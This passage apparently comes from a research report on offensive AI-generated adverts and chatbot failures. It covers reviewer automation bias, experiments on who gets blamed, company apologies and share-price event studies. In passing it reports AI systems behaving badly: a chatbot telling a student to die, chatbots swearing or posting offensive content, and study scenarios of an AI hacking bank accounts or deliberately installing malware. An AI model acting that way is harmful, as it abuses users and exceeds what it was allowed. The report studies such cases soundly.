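Someone at the company seems to have known about the accident. The company's defence suggests this, unless the company thought of it afterwards, and the video also gives van Gogh a metal replacement for his severed ear. Whoever made it was deliberately playing with artists' injuries. A reviewer who raised the accident would probably have been told that it was the point of the video.

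AI made the video possible on a fashion house's budget, but people seem to have supplied the offensive content. It is still fair to ask whether the video was in poor taste. Kahlo painted her own broken body many times, so the subject isn't forbidden, but she wasn't using it to sell clothes, and she is no longer alive to object to the video.

### The same failure without AI: Converse

In September 2026, the Nike-owned shoe company Converse published an Instagram advert showing the K-pop singer Karina holding a pair of trainers. Critics said that a white triangle of light on her skirt looked like a Ku Klux Klan hood, and that the shoes hung like the feet of a lynching victim. Converse removed the picture and apologised. It declined to say how it screens adverts or how this one was approved, according to ABC News' *Converse apologizes and pulls sneaker ad that critics said included racist imagery*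 (2026).

There is no evidence that Converse used AI. Neither ABC News nor CBS News' *Converse apologizes for sneaker ad after critics say it uses racist imagery* (2026) mentions AI, and 徐's Taiwanese report, *Karina代言廣告衰捲爭議！遭疑畫面「藏三K黨」 Converse急認錯* (2026), says Karina did a photo shoot for the company's advert. The picture was probably an ordinary photograph with unlucky lighting, though a photo shoot doesn't rule out some AI retouching.

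Some commenters defended Converse on the ground that the resemblance was unintentional, and Euronews' *Shameful or faux outrage* (2026) put the dispute in its headline. Intention matters when deciding how angry to be with Converse, but much less when judging whether the review worked, because a reviewer's job includes spotting unintended resemblances.

Lee Merritt, a civil rights lawyer in Texas, complained about "what got past legal, marketing and leadership at every step". He assumed that all those people had looked at the picture. If they had, they were probably looking at the shoes, the singer and the contract. A triangle of light is easy to miss when nobody has asked what else the picture resembles.

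Companies were publishing offensive adverts long before they could generate them with AI. The BL:UF's *They've Done This Before* (2026) lists 32 large companies that faced serious accusations of racial or ethnic insensitivity over an advert, product or campaign between 2006 and 2026. It found a documented change of policy afterwards at five and no verified change at 25, while the cases of Converse and the retailer Target were still unresolved. The BL:UF is a small outlet, and its count would miss a company that quietly improved its reviews. Even so, an advertising department that adopts AI may be adding it to a review process that was already weak.

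AI could still make matters worse by reducing the number of people involved. A photo shoot needs a photographer, a stylist, a model and several assistants, and any of them might point out a problem. One employee can produce an AI advert alone and show it to a manager. If each person who handles an advert has a 10% chance of noticing a problem and speaking up, the chance that at least one does so is 65% with ten people and 19% with two. These figures assume that people notice problems independently, which colleagues often don't, so a larger crew, such as Converse presumably had, helps less than this calculation implies.

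### Two different complaints

People may object to an AI-made advert because of what it shows or because it was made with AI. News reports often don't distinguish between these objections, and a company that mistakes one for the other will fix the wrong problem.

Voyager's advert drew complaints about both its content and its use of AI. Some critics called it a stereotype of Pasifika. Nate001, who started the forum thread about the advert, complained that Voyager had joined the "AI Slop train" and praised another company, Chorus, for making its latest advert "properly". Using human actors to tell the same joke would have resolved Nate001's complaint about AI but not the other critics' objections.

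A simple way to tell them apart is to imagine that a person had made the same thing. The Kahlo video would still offend with an actress at the wheel, and so would the Microsoft poll if an editor had written it. The Vanderbilt email would mostly have passed for a dull but decent message. Its readers were upset that somebody had left the expression of sympathy to an AI.

The test works less well when AI invents members of an ethnic group. In 2023, New Zealand's National Party used AI-generated pictures in attack adverts, and the television presenter Laura Tupou criticised it for creating fake Māori and Pasifika people (Newshub, *AM host Laura Tupou criticises National for creating fake Māori Pasifika people*, 2023). The party's leader, Christopher Luxon, replied that a stock photograph of an actor playing a nurse was just as fake.

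Luxon was right that neither picture shows a real nurse. But the actor agreed to appear, got paid and could have refused to play a criminal. An actor can also tell the director that a costume or gesture is wrong, so replacing the actor removes someone who might have caught the problem. In The Coconet's *The Cost of "Just Playing with AI"*, Pacific artists also say that image generators copy their work without permission and lighten dark skin to suit Western ideals. Even a careful critic may be making both complaints at once, since one is about how a company makes a picture and the other is about the skin colour it shows.

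### What an AI label does

As a stunt, the anonymous artist SHL0MS posted a real Monet on X, called it AI-generated and asked people to explain why it was worse than a real Monet. Thousands did, many criticising the brushwork and composition, according to Sleek's *How SHL0MS Turned a Monet Water Lilies Painting Into Viral Performance Art*. The question invited criticism, so people who saw nothing wrong with the painting had little reason to reply.

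Controlled experiments find a similar effect with messages of sympathy. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, who described an emotional situation and received a reply written by AI. Participants who were told that a person had written the reply found it more empathic and more supportive. The difference was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which make up most of a condolence message.

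Hiding the use of AI would not fully protect a sender. Some participants who received a "human" reply suspected that AI had helped with it, and they rated it lower too.

Part of the objection seems to be about effort. Liu, Kang and Wei (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance*, asked 208 adults to write to an imaginary friend about a personal matter such as burnout. Everyone received a suitable reply. Participants who learned that the friend had used AI to improve the reply thought the friend had made less effort, and felt less satisfied with the friendship, than those who believed the friend had written it alone. Participants also judged the friend less favourably when another person had helped. So a university might also offend people if it disclosed that it had paid an agency to write its condolences.

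People don't expect the same personal effort in adverts, but an AI label seems to make adverts less effective too. In *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness*, Lee, Todri and colleagues found that adverts made entirely by AI attracted about 19% more clicks than those made by human experts, but telling people that AI was involved reduced an advert's effectiveness by nearly a third. In *AI in Disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) studied more than 500 million showings of online adverts. People clicked on 0.76% of the AI-made ones and 0.65% of the others, and the AI-made adverts did best when they didn't look AI-made. That comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because advertisers chose which adverts to make with AI.

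None of these studies measured offence, and a person can click less or feel less comforted without being insulted. The studies do suggest that companies have a commercial reason not to disclose their use of AI. They also suggest that keeping quiet is riskier for a condolence than for a shoe advert, because readers of a condolence care who wrote it and may work out that AI did.

### Do reviewers trust the machine too much?

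Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. People may follow a wrong suggestion, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. This bias would be a natural explanation for bad AI adverts, since an employee could ask for a draft, get something fluent and approve it after a glance.

There is strong evidence from other kinds of work that people miss errors when they rely on automated aids. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that usually raised the alarm. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid on the same events. Experience reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch,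 Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from AI. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

Better AI can make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI help of varying quality in judging job applications. Those with better AI put in less effort and judged less accurately than those with worse AI. A reviewer who has read 200 good drafts from a current model may be even more tempted to skim the next one.

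There is less evidence about writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and its suggestions shifted both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards. In *Breaking News* (2024), Brigham, Gao and colleagues traced articles from two news agencies back to the chatbot conversations behind them. On a measure of shared wording where 1 means identical, the typical published article scored 0.62 against the chatbot's draft. The journalists had changed some of the text but kept a lot of it, perhaps because they trusted the chatbot or because they read the draft properly and liked it.

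A reviewer's task also differs from a radiologist's because the radiologist gets the AI's opinion on whether a scan contains a tumour, while an advert generator gives no opinion on whether its advert is offensive. The reviewer may treat a polished draft as if it came with such an opinion, but none of these studies tests that. Research on labels suggests the opposite, since people who know that AI wrote something tend to judge it more harshly. However, employees working to a deadline may not react like the participants in that research.

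Automation bias doesn't explain the cases very well either. Nobody seems to have read the Microsoft poll, so a reviewer can't have trusted it too much. The people behind the Voyager and Kahlo adverts apparently liked the idea. Vanderbilt's diversity office may have accepted its draft too readily, and the misplaced plural supports that, but its readers objected mainly to the use of ChatGPT. The Ottawa food bank case fits better, if Microsoft's reviewer did see the text.

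Boredom may matter at least as much as trust. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for particular objects in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Offensive drafts are also rare, so a reviewer may miss them whether a person or an AI wrote them.

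A company could test its own reviewers by planting ten drafts that a panel has already found offensive among 200 ordinary ones. It would tell half the reviewers that AI wrote all the drafts and the other half that colleagues did. If the first half catch fewer of the ten, the reviewers trust AI too much. If both halves miss most of them, switching back to human copywriters won't solve the problem.

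## Whom do people blame, and does the company's reply change it?

Most people hold a company responsible when its AI system misbehaves. Researchers disagree about whether people blame the company more or less than they would for an employee's mistake, and the best-known experiments have produced opposite results.

### When people forgive an algorithm

*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments on companies' mistakes. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and others read that a person had.

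One experiment used an offensive advert from an invented electronics retailer. The retailer raised money for the World Health Organization during the Covid pandemic under a headline that ended "Destroy the Chinese Virus", then apologised and changed it. The 157 participants could donate up to 150 cents of their own pay through the retailer. They gave an average of 21 cents if they had read that algorithms designed the advert, and 8 cents if they had read that managers did. Donations to a health charity are an odd measure of what people think of a shop, though participants did give up real money.

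In five of the other experiments, participants rated the brand itself. Higher scores are better.

| What went wrong | People in the experiment | Rating if an algorithm erred | Rating if a person erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty cruise control in cars | 251 | 4.59 | 4.17 |
| Investment losses, plain program | 372 | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| Investment losses, program called Charles | 372 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Offensive tweets shown to users, plain algorithm | 310 | 4.76 | 4.20 |
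| Offensive tweets shown to users, algorithm that learns from data | 310 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| University applicants' test scores misused | 400 | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| University applicants' personalities underrated | 400 | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Unsuitable clothes, chosen without the customer | 328 | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| Unsuitable clothes, chosen with the customer | 328 | 3.41 | 3.48 |

An error harmed the brand less when it came from a plain program doing measurable work out of sight than when it came from a person. The differences were modest, between a quarter and two-fifths of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Srinivasan and Abi argue that people see less agency in an algorithm, meaning less capacity to intend and to act, and so hold it less responsible. In the cruise-control experiment, participants rated the algorithm lower than the employees on both agency and responsibility.

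The advantage of having a program rather than a person make the error disappeared when the program had a human name, learned from data or worked with the customer. It reversed when the task was subjective. In that experiment, a university had rated Asian-American applicants too low on traits such as likability and courage, and participants thought worse of the university if an algorithm rather than a person had done the rating.

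A modern company chatbot often has a name, usually runs on a model that learned from data, talks to customers and has to judge what is tactful. Each of these four features removed or reversed the advantage when Srinivasan and Abi tested it separately. Their combined effect is unknown, but a company shouldn't expect its chatbot to get the leniency that people showed a cruise-control program.

### When a chatbot is worse than a person

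*Rage Against the Machine* (Pavone, Meyer-Waarden and Munzel, 2023) reports three experiments on failed customer service. Customers blamed the company more after dealing with a chatbot than with a human agent, and they mainly felt frustrated. They didn't think the chatbot had intended or controlled the outcome, so they held the company responsible instead.

Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues, in *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, found a similar pattern in what customers planned to do next. In their first experiment, 286 students at an Asian business school imagined failing to book a restaurant table, then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they would avoid the restaurant. The average was 5.31 after a human agent failed them and 5.95 after a plain chatbot did. The difference is about 0.8 of a standard deviation, roughly twice the largest gap in the table above.

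The difference depended on the stakes. When the dinner was for a wedding anniversary, the scores were 5.04 for the person and 6.02 for the plain chatbot. For an ordinary dinner, the researchers found no reliable difference.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict may come from what the researchers measured. Srinivasan and Abi asked about the brand and about the "source of the error" (the algorithm or the employees), while Pavone and colleagues asked how much responsibility the company bore. Answers to these questions can move in opposite directions. Suppose an employee's mistake provokes ten units of blame, six for the employee and four for the company, and the same mistake by a chatbot provokes seven, one for the chatbot and six for the company. People would be less angry overall about the chatbot's mistake but would blame the company more.

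But measurement can't be the whole explanation. Avoiding a restaurant is a reaction to the brand, much like giving the brand a low rating, yet Kuanr and colleagues found that the chatbot did more damage.

The type of failure explains more. Most of Srinivasan and Abi's participants read about a mistake that had happened to somebody else, in a process that customers never saw. When the algorithm worked directly with customers, it lost its advantage. In the restaurant experiment, participants imagined that they were the customer, and the chatbot did worse than the person. So the machine seems to compare less well with a person as the failure gets closer to the participant's own experience. Kuanr and colleagues suggest that customers feel they can still do something about the problem when dealing with a person, but feel helpless with a chatbot.

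Srinivasan and Abi also disagree with Pavone and colleagues about whether people blame the company. Both teams start from the premise that people don't think a machine acts intentionally. Srinivasan and Abi argue that this makes people more forgiving of the brand, while Pavone and colleagues argue that it makes people blame the company instead.

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) shows how much people's answers about blame depend on the question they are asked. In its first study, 180 people read about moral violations by AI systems, including a photo app that tagged Black people as gorillas. Asked to divide responsibility among four parties, they assigned 8% to the AI, 40% to its programmer, 35% to the company and 17% to the government. Since a programmer usually works for a company, most of the blame went to the people and firms behind the system.

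When people have to divide blame into shares that add up to 100%, giving the AI less means giving someone else more. In Joo's second study, 163 people instead rated each party separately. Describing the AI as more human raised its blame without reducing anyone else's. People apparently don't have a fixed amount of blame to assign, so blaming the AI less doesn't necessarily mean blaming the company more.

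A single experiment could settle much of this. Participants would read the same tactless message, attributed to either a chatbot or an employee and addressed to either them or a stranger, then rate the company's responsibility and their opinion of the brand. On the present evidence, a company should expect a chatbot that fails a customer in conversation to do at least as much harm as an employee who does.

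### Does a humanlike chatbot get the company off the hook?

Giving a chatbot a name, a face or a friendly manner makes people more willing to blame it. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes earlier work in which people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task. De Freitas (2025) warns companies in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* that people judge humanised AI more harshly.

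It is less obvious that the company benefits. In Joo's third study, 101 people read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Some were told the AI was Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar. Tony received 10% of the responsibility, compared with 6% for the nameless version, and the company's share was 23% with Tony and 29% without. This is weak evidence of scapegoating, because the fall in the company's share only just passes the usual statistical threshold, and only on a test that looks for change in one direction. In the second study, where shares didn't have to add up to a fixed total, the company's blame was higher with a humanlike AI (6.04 out of 7) than without one (5.63), though that difference could be chance.

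The brand experiments seem to contradict each other more sharply. In Srinivasan and Abi's experiment, ratings of the company were half a point lower when the investment program was called Charles. In the restaurant experiment, a humanlike chatbot did less harm than a plain one, with avoidance scores of 5.62 and 5.95. Pavone and colleagues also suggest that humanlike visual cues might reduce blame of the company.

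In both sets of scores, the humanlike machine falls between the plain machine and the person. People reacted worst to a human error with the investments, so making the program seem human hurt the brand. Making the restaurant's chatbot seem human helped, because there people reacted worst to the plain chatbot. A company can therefore judge whether a persona will protect it by asking whether its customers would rather have dealt with a person, as they probably would when a chatbot handles their complaints.

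This is still a poor reason to make a chatbot chatty. Kuanr and colleagues found less avoidance when a humanlike chatbot was sociable than when it stuck to the task, but their sociable chatbot said things like "Yes, Dear. Happy to help." Many customers would be more offended by a restaurant's software calling them "dear" than by not getting a table. Woolworths' Olive annoyed callers with this kind of warmth. The experiments on personas measured reactions to friendly machines that failed at their jobs, and did not test cases where the friendliness itself was the problem.

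### The provider, the employee and the user

Consumers are more likely to blame the company using a chatbot than the company that developed it. Research Live's *Brands deemed ‘most to blame’ for chatbot errors, study suggests* reports a YouGov survey of 18,000 consumers in 17 markets. Asked who was most responsible for ensuring a chatbot's information is accurate, 54% chose the company using it and 26% its developer. Only 3% chose customers, and another 3% said nobody was to blame.

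The same survey suggests that people are slightly more lenient towards chatbots. 71% thought companies should generally be responsible for wrong information from their chatbots, compared with 76% for customer service staff and 79% for websites. Answers about chatbots varied much more between countries, from 57% in France to 81% in the UK. If a retailer buys its chatbot from a large AI developer, British customers may not blame the developer for its mistakes.

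An employee who works with the AI may also get more blame than expected. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described a two-member bank team that had made a bad mistake over loans, without indicating which member caused it. Across four studies with 296 to 602 participants each, people assigned the human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined being that human. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, which left the human as the one who could have objected.

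Those studies looked at how responsibility was divided within the team, not between the team and the bank. They still suggest that whoever approves AI-made adverts may be easy to blame after a scandal, even if the company had asked that person for 200 approvals in one afternoon.

People sometimes blame the AI most. In the first study of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame score of 78 and the user 45. But the scenario included only the AI and the user. In Joo's study, where the list also included a programmer, a company and a government, the photo-tagging AI and similar systems received 8%.

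*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 people in the US. Many wanted users and the public, as well as government and industry, to help deal with the risks, which is a separate question from who caused them. Participants readily recognised faults in an output but often missed earlier ones, such as in how a developer had collected its data. The provider may therefore get less of the blame, since an insulted customer can see the shop's logo but not the training data.

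Blame can also fall on companies that did nothing wrong. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, told participants about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work. Participants thought worse of AIs in general when the assistant was an AI, but they didn't think worse of humans in general when it was a named human. One bank's abusive chatbot might therefore make customers warier of other banks' chatbots.

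### Is offence different from error?

Much of this evidence is about mistakes rather than offensive outputs. The restaurant chatbot failed to make a booking, Pavone and colleagues studied poor service, and YouGov asked about accuracy. The loan studies by Nyilasy and colleagues covered discrimination but not insulting text.

Srinivasan and Abi tested offensive content twice, once with the virus headline and once with the tweets, which Twitter's algorithm had displayed but not written. Joo's first study included the photo tags and an AI that showed discriminatory attitudes towards disabled people. One of the 24 scenarios in the survey by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues involved racist stereotypes. The virus headline is therefore the closest match to a company publishing an offensive AI-made advert. In that test, 157 participants decided what to do with $1.50.

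People may react differently to offensive outputs than to other errors. A wrong refund costs the customer the same whether a person or a machine made the mistake, but an insult hurts partly because somebody meant it. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more outraged by humans who discriminated than by AIs that did. But in Srinivasan and Abi's experiment, people judged a university more harshly when an algorithm, rather than a person, had misjudged applicants' characters. Customers may be less angry with a machine than with a person but still think the company should not have used one for the job.

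An insult from a chatbot could therefore feel less personal than one from an employee but harm the company more. This is a guess, though it would be easy to test.

### Apologies, excuses and denials

A company can answer a complaint with an apology, an excuse or a denial. *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication* (Choi, 2024) compares these three replies in AI crises. In an apology, the company accepts responsibility and expresses regret. In an excuse, it admits that something happened but plays down its control over it. DPD came close to this when it attributed its chatbot's swearing to an error after an update. In a denial, the company rejects responsibility, often by blaming someone else.

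Blaming the user is a form of denial. Microsoft first blamed users for Tay's posts, then apologised later. Air Canada went further and tried to blame its chatbot in a legal case over wrong information about fares. Real statements often mix types of reply, as xAI's did when it apologised for Grok's posts and also traced them to a code change.

The best apology depends on the offence. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compares rote, explanatory and empathetic apologies from a chatbot. For a biased answer, participants preferred empathy to explanation, perhaps because explaining why a model is biased sounds too much like making an excuse. Some participants didn't think the biased answer called for any apology, just as raters disagree about what is offensive. Part of the audience will likewise think a public apology for an advert is unnecessary, however good the apology is.

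The apparent author of the reply also matters. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* describes an experiment with an invented chocolate company whose bars had made people ill. Participants found the company's statements less credible when they believed AI had written them. After a chatbot offends someone, a person should write the apology, and the company should make that clear.

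Evidence about celebrities also favours remorse. Corvinus University's *Instagram crisis statements* (2026) describes a study of statements by 15 celebrities and the 450 most-liked comments beneath them. Open remorse drew visibly more support, while deflection drew negative comments. But the celebrities chose their own replies, and those who deflected may have had worse things to explain. Fans are also more forgiving than most customers.

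### An airline that blamed its customers

Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, tested company replies that blame the user directly. They call this "mirroring" because the company turns the accusation back on the public. In a preliminary study, 58 US consumers read about a chatbot failure and disagreed about who was responsible, which gives a company some room to dispute the blame.

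In the main experiment, 586 US participants read a news story about a chatbot failure at an invented airline. Depending on the version, the story blamed the airline, the chatbot, the chatbot's developer or the customers. Participants then read a reply in which the airline blamed customers, with or without sympathy for them, and rated the airline's reputation from 1 to 7.

Expressing sympathy improved the airline's reputation score. The score was about 4.3 in both groups the researchers compared when the airline expressed sympathy, and 3.96 in one group and 3.46 in the other when it did not. Participants also felt more empathy towards the airline when it had shown empathy to its customers.

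The paper doesn't make clear who was in those two groups. The design compares stories blaming the airline with stories blaming anyone else, including customers, but the results label the groups "consumers" and "others". The conclusion fits the labels in the results, since it describes the reply without empathy as least effective after stories that blamed the airline, the chatbot or the developer. If those labels are right, the airline did worst when it coldly accused customers whom the press hadn't accused, which makes sense.

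The larger limitation is that every participant read a denial, so the experiment can't show that denial works better than an apology or silence. The claim that empathic mirroring can "significantly reduce" reputational damage means only that it did less damage than blaming customers without empathy.

Some people blame the user. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants who considered bad behaviour by AI often also criticised the person using it. One said, "You can always just walk away." That criticism would fit the DPD case, where the customer had asked the chatbot to swear, but it would be grossly unfair to the Michigan student who was doing his homework when Gemini told him to die. YouGov's 3% suggests that few people initially blame customers when the problem is wrong information.

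### When a good reply is not an accountable one

Accountability requires that an identifiable person or body explain what happened and that someone else be able to impose consequences. The experiments on company replies mostly measure whether people like or believe the company afterwards, and a company can do well on those measures without explaining anything.

The airline's empathic denial, for example, offered customers sympathy but still blamed them for the failure. If customers had caused it by attacking the chatbot, an honest account would include that, along with why the chatbot was open to attack. If they hadn't, the accusation would be false, and the sympathy would only make it more pleasant to read.

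In another experiment, Srinivasan and Abi told 368 people how a carmaker would prevent another cruise-control fault. After an algorithm's error, the brand scored 4.71 if the company promised more technological supervision and 4.13 if it promised more supervision by managers. The researchers advise marketers not to publicise human supervision of algorithms after such errors. A company that followed this advice after an offensive chatbot reply would not tell outsiders whether a person now checks the output, which is one of the most useful things they could learn. The advice may not work for chatbots, because supervising a car's control system is very different from supervising what a chatbot says.

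Apologies can be just as uninformative. Converse apologised for its trainer advert but did not explain how it was approved. That is better than telling the public they imagined the problem, but people still don't know whether the next advert will go through the same process.

In an accountable reply, the company would state what its system produced, how many people saw it, what it thinks the cause was and what it has changed. It would also name someone who answers for the system and tell the offended customer where to complain if the reply isn't good enough. It could express sympathy as well. None of the experiments above tested a reply like this, so its effect on reputation is unknown. On the first day, it would probably make the company look worse than a graceful denial would, because it admits more.

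*When the Algorithm Becomes the Brand Crisis* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that the evidence supports claims about immediate reactions such as blame and trust more strongly than claims about lasting reputation. Real customers may learn a month after a company's denial that it was false, but participants in an online experiment rate the denial and leave. The airline experiment included no second news story.

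## What do these incidents cost the company?

Experiments can show that people think worse of a company after its AI offends them, but not how much money the company loses as a result. The company may lose customers, spend staff time on apologies or withdraw a product, and outsiders rarely learn how much this costs. Most of the research measures changes in share price, because a listed company's share price is public.

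### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news moved a share price. Researchers work out how the share normally moves with the market, using a period before the news, and then calculate:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly the share responds when it does. Suppose α is 0 and β is 1.2. If the market falls 1% on the day a company's chatbot makes the news, the share should fall 1.2%. If the share falls 4% instead, the abnormal return is −2.8%.

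Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked early or investors reacted slowly. *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* (Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat, 2023) uses a window from five days before a fine to five days after it. The total reflects what investors expect the news to cost the company, and their estimate may be wrong.

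The formula does not show what caused the −2.8%. *The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence* (Chinchankar, 2022) found no consistent effect on share prices from three stories: an Amazon recruiting tool that marked down women's CVs, complaints that Apple's credit card gave women lower limits, and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. But on the day of the Amazon story, the US Postal Service also proposed a 10% price rise that would have increased Amazon's costs, and the formula cannot separate the effects of the two events.

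This is weak evidence. It comes from an undergraduate thesis that averaged the returns of ten large technology companies, including Oracle and Tesla, which had nothing to do with Amazon's recruiting. If Amazon alone had lost 3%, the average would have dropped by only 0.3%.

### Share prices after AI failures

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' market value. Shares fell more at small companies than at large ones. Recent failures also did more damage than older ones, perhaps because investors had become less forgiving or because companies had begun to trust AI with more important work.

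Investors reacted most strongly to inaccuracy, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. Fairness is the closest match to offence, so an advert that stereotypes an ethnic group would probably belong in the category with the smallest effect. This suggests that demeaning content costs a company less than wrong answers do. However, a chatbot that tells a user to die looks more like a safety failure, which had the second-largest effect, so the ranking doesn't give a single cost for all offensive outputs.

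*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21.04% at five US financial firms after AI incidents, and a fall of 0.13% across the financial industry over three days. By comparison, the typical short-term loss was about 1–2% in the research on corporate scandals that Méndez-Suárez and colleagues reviewed.

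A sample of five firms is enough to show that large losses sometimes follow AI incidents, but it is too small to establish what a typical incident costs, because one disaster can dominate the average. If one firm had lost 90% of its value and the other four had lost 3.8% each, the average would be 21.04%, and a standard test could not rule out a true average of zero. The firms with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flow than other firms. The incidents may have caused these problems, or firms already in trouble may have been more likely to have both incidents and share-price collapses. These results don't justify a bank budgeting for a 21% loss in case its chatbot swears.

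### A loss that stopped being significant

Research on cyberattacks is older and larger, and it gives a reason to distrust even the modest results. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) examined security incidents at North American companies between 2012 and 2022. In one version of the analysis, covering 126 incidents at 48 companies, shares lost an average of 0.84% over three days. The usual test gave a t-statistic of −2.58, which is beyond the threshold of about −1.96 that researchers normally use to call a loss statistically significant.

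The researchers then made two corrections. Companies that suffer cyberattacks tend to be similar, so their shares often move together, and 126 incidents provide less information than 126 unrelated ones would. The average correlation was only 0.012, but correcting for it reduced the statistic to −2.10. Shares also swing more than usual in both directions around big news, so a sizeable average loss is more likely to arise by chance. Correcting for this as well reduced the statistic to −1.23, which is not significant.

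The average loss was still 0.84%, but it was no longer statistically significant. For data breaches alone, the loss was 1.2–1.3% and remained weakly significant.

Studies of AI incidents need the same corrections, and probably need them more. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings, and the shares of large American technology companies often rise and fall together. A study that treats each of their incidents as independent will understate the uncertainty in its results.

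### 510 bad days for retailers

*Beyond the Spike* (Pauwels, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) looked for every day on which a handful of American fashion and fast-food chains, including McDonald's and Abercrombie & Fitch, had unusually heavy negative news coverage. This method includes forgotten incidents, which event studies usually miss because they start with incidents already known as scandals. The study found 510 incidents between 2010 and 2015. None was chosen for involving AI, and offensive adverts were only a small part of the total, which also included lawsuits, supply problems and executives' misconduct.

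Most of the incidents did no visible harm to the share price. In 26% of cases, the tone of media coverage dipped on the day and recovered immediately, and the average abnormal return over the week was −3.5%, compared with +0.6% in the other 74%. The average across all cases was about −0.5%, close to the cyberattack result.

The researchers hope managers can use such patterns to tell early on which incidents will become crises, but that seems optimistic. Their model's typical error on incidents it hadn't seen was about 7.6 percentage points, more than twice the average loss in the worse group. A manager would also have to wait for the media's tone to recover before recognising the pattern, and by then investors would have reacted.

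They also advise retailers to issue fewer press releases. When media coverage dipped briefly and the company issued at least five press releases, the average return was −9.3%. But a company with a serious problem has more to announce, so the damage may have led to the press releases. The finding therefore doesn't show that a retailer should apologise less after publishing a racist advert.

### Have investors already paid?

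A small fall in the share price on the day of an incident could mean that investors had expected something like it. Suppose a scandal would reduce a company's value from $100 million to $95 million. If investors think there is a 20% chance of one, they will value the company at $99 million beforehand. When the scandal happens, the shares will fall by about 4%, and an event study of that day would leave out the 1% already lost.

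Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, argue that investors price AI's social risks in advance. They compared companies outside the technology industry by their ESG scores, which rate environmental, social and governance performance. In roughly the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the lowest-rated fifth had abnormal returns of −2.9% and the highest-rated fifth gained about 1%. The gap stayed at about 4 percentage points after the researchers controlled for how much each company stood to gain from AI.

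Their explanation starts from this formula for the chance of a damaging incident:

p = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

Here z is the company's AI use and s is the quality of its social-risk management, both from 0 to 1. The constant p₀ is the risk without AI, and η sets how strongly AI adds to it. Because of the square, improving s from 0 to 0.5 removes three-quarters of the added risk, and going from 0.5 to 1 removes the remaining quarter. The formula is an assumption, but the share prices fit it reasonably well. The worst-rated companies did much worse than the middle ones, while companies from the middle upwards differed little.

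Later returns make the case less convincing. In 2023 and 2024, an investor who bought low-rated companies with high exposure to AI and bet against similar high-rated ones would have made about 55%. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this gain as a reward for bearing the risk of an AI disaster. It could also mean that investors had overreacted in 2022, or that the disasters they feared hadn't happened.

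Either way, the effect is weak evidence about offence, because the strongest link was with scores for privacy and data security. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), which draws on 7,787 articles from The Wall Street Journal, also concludes that the market prices different types of AI risk differently. A company can't assume that its share price includes the cost of an insulting chatbot just because it includes some other AI risk.

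### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the US must describe their most significant risks in their annual reports, and they take some care over it. According to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), false or incomplete disclosures can lead to action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), private lawsuits or even criminal charges. Companies must disclose a risk if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If offensive outputs cost companies a lot of money, these reports should mention them.

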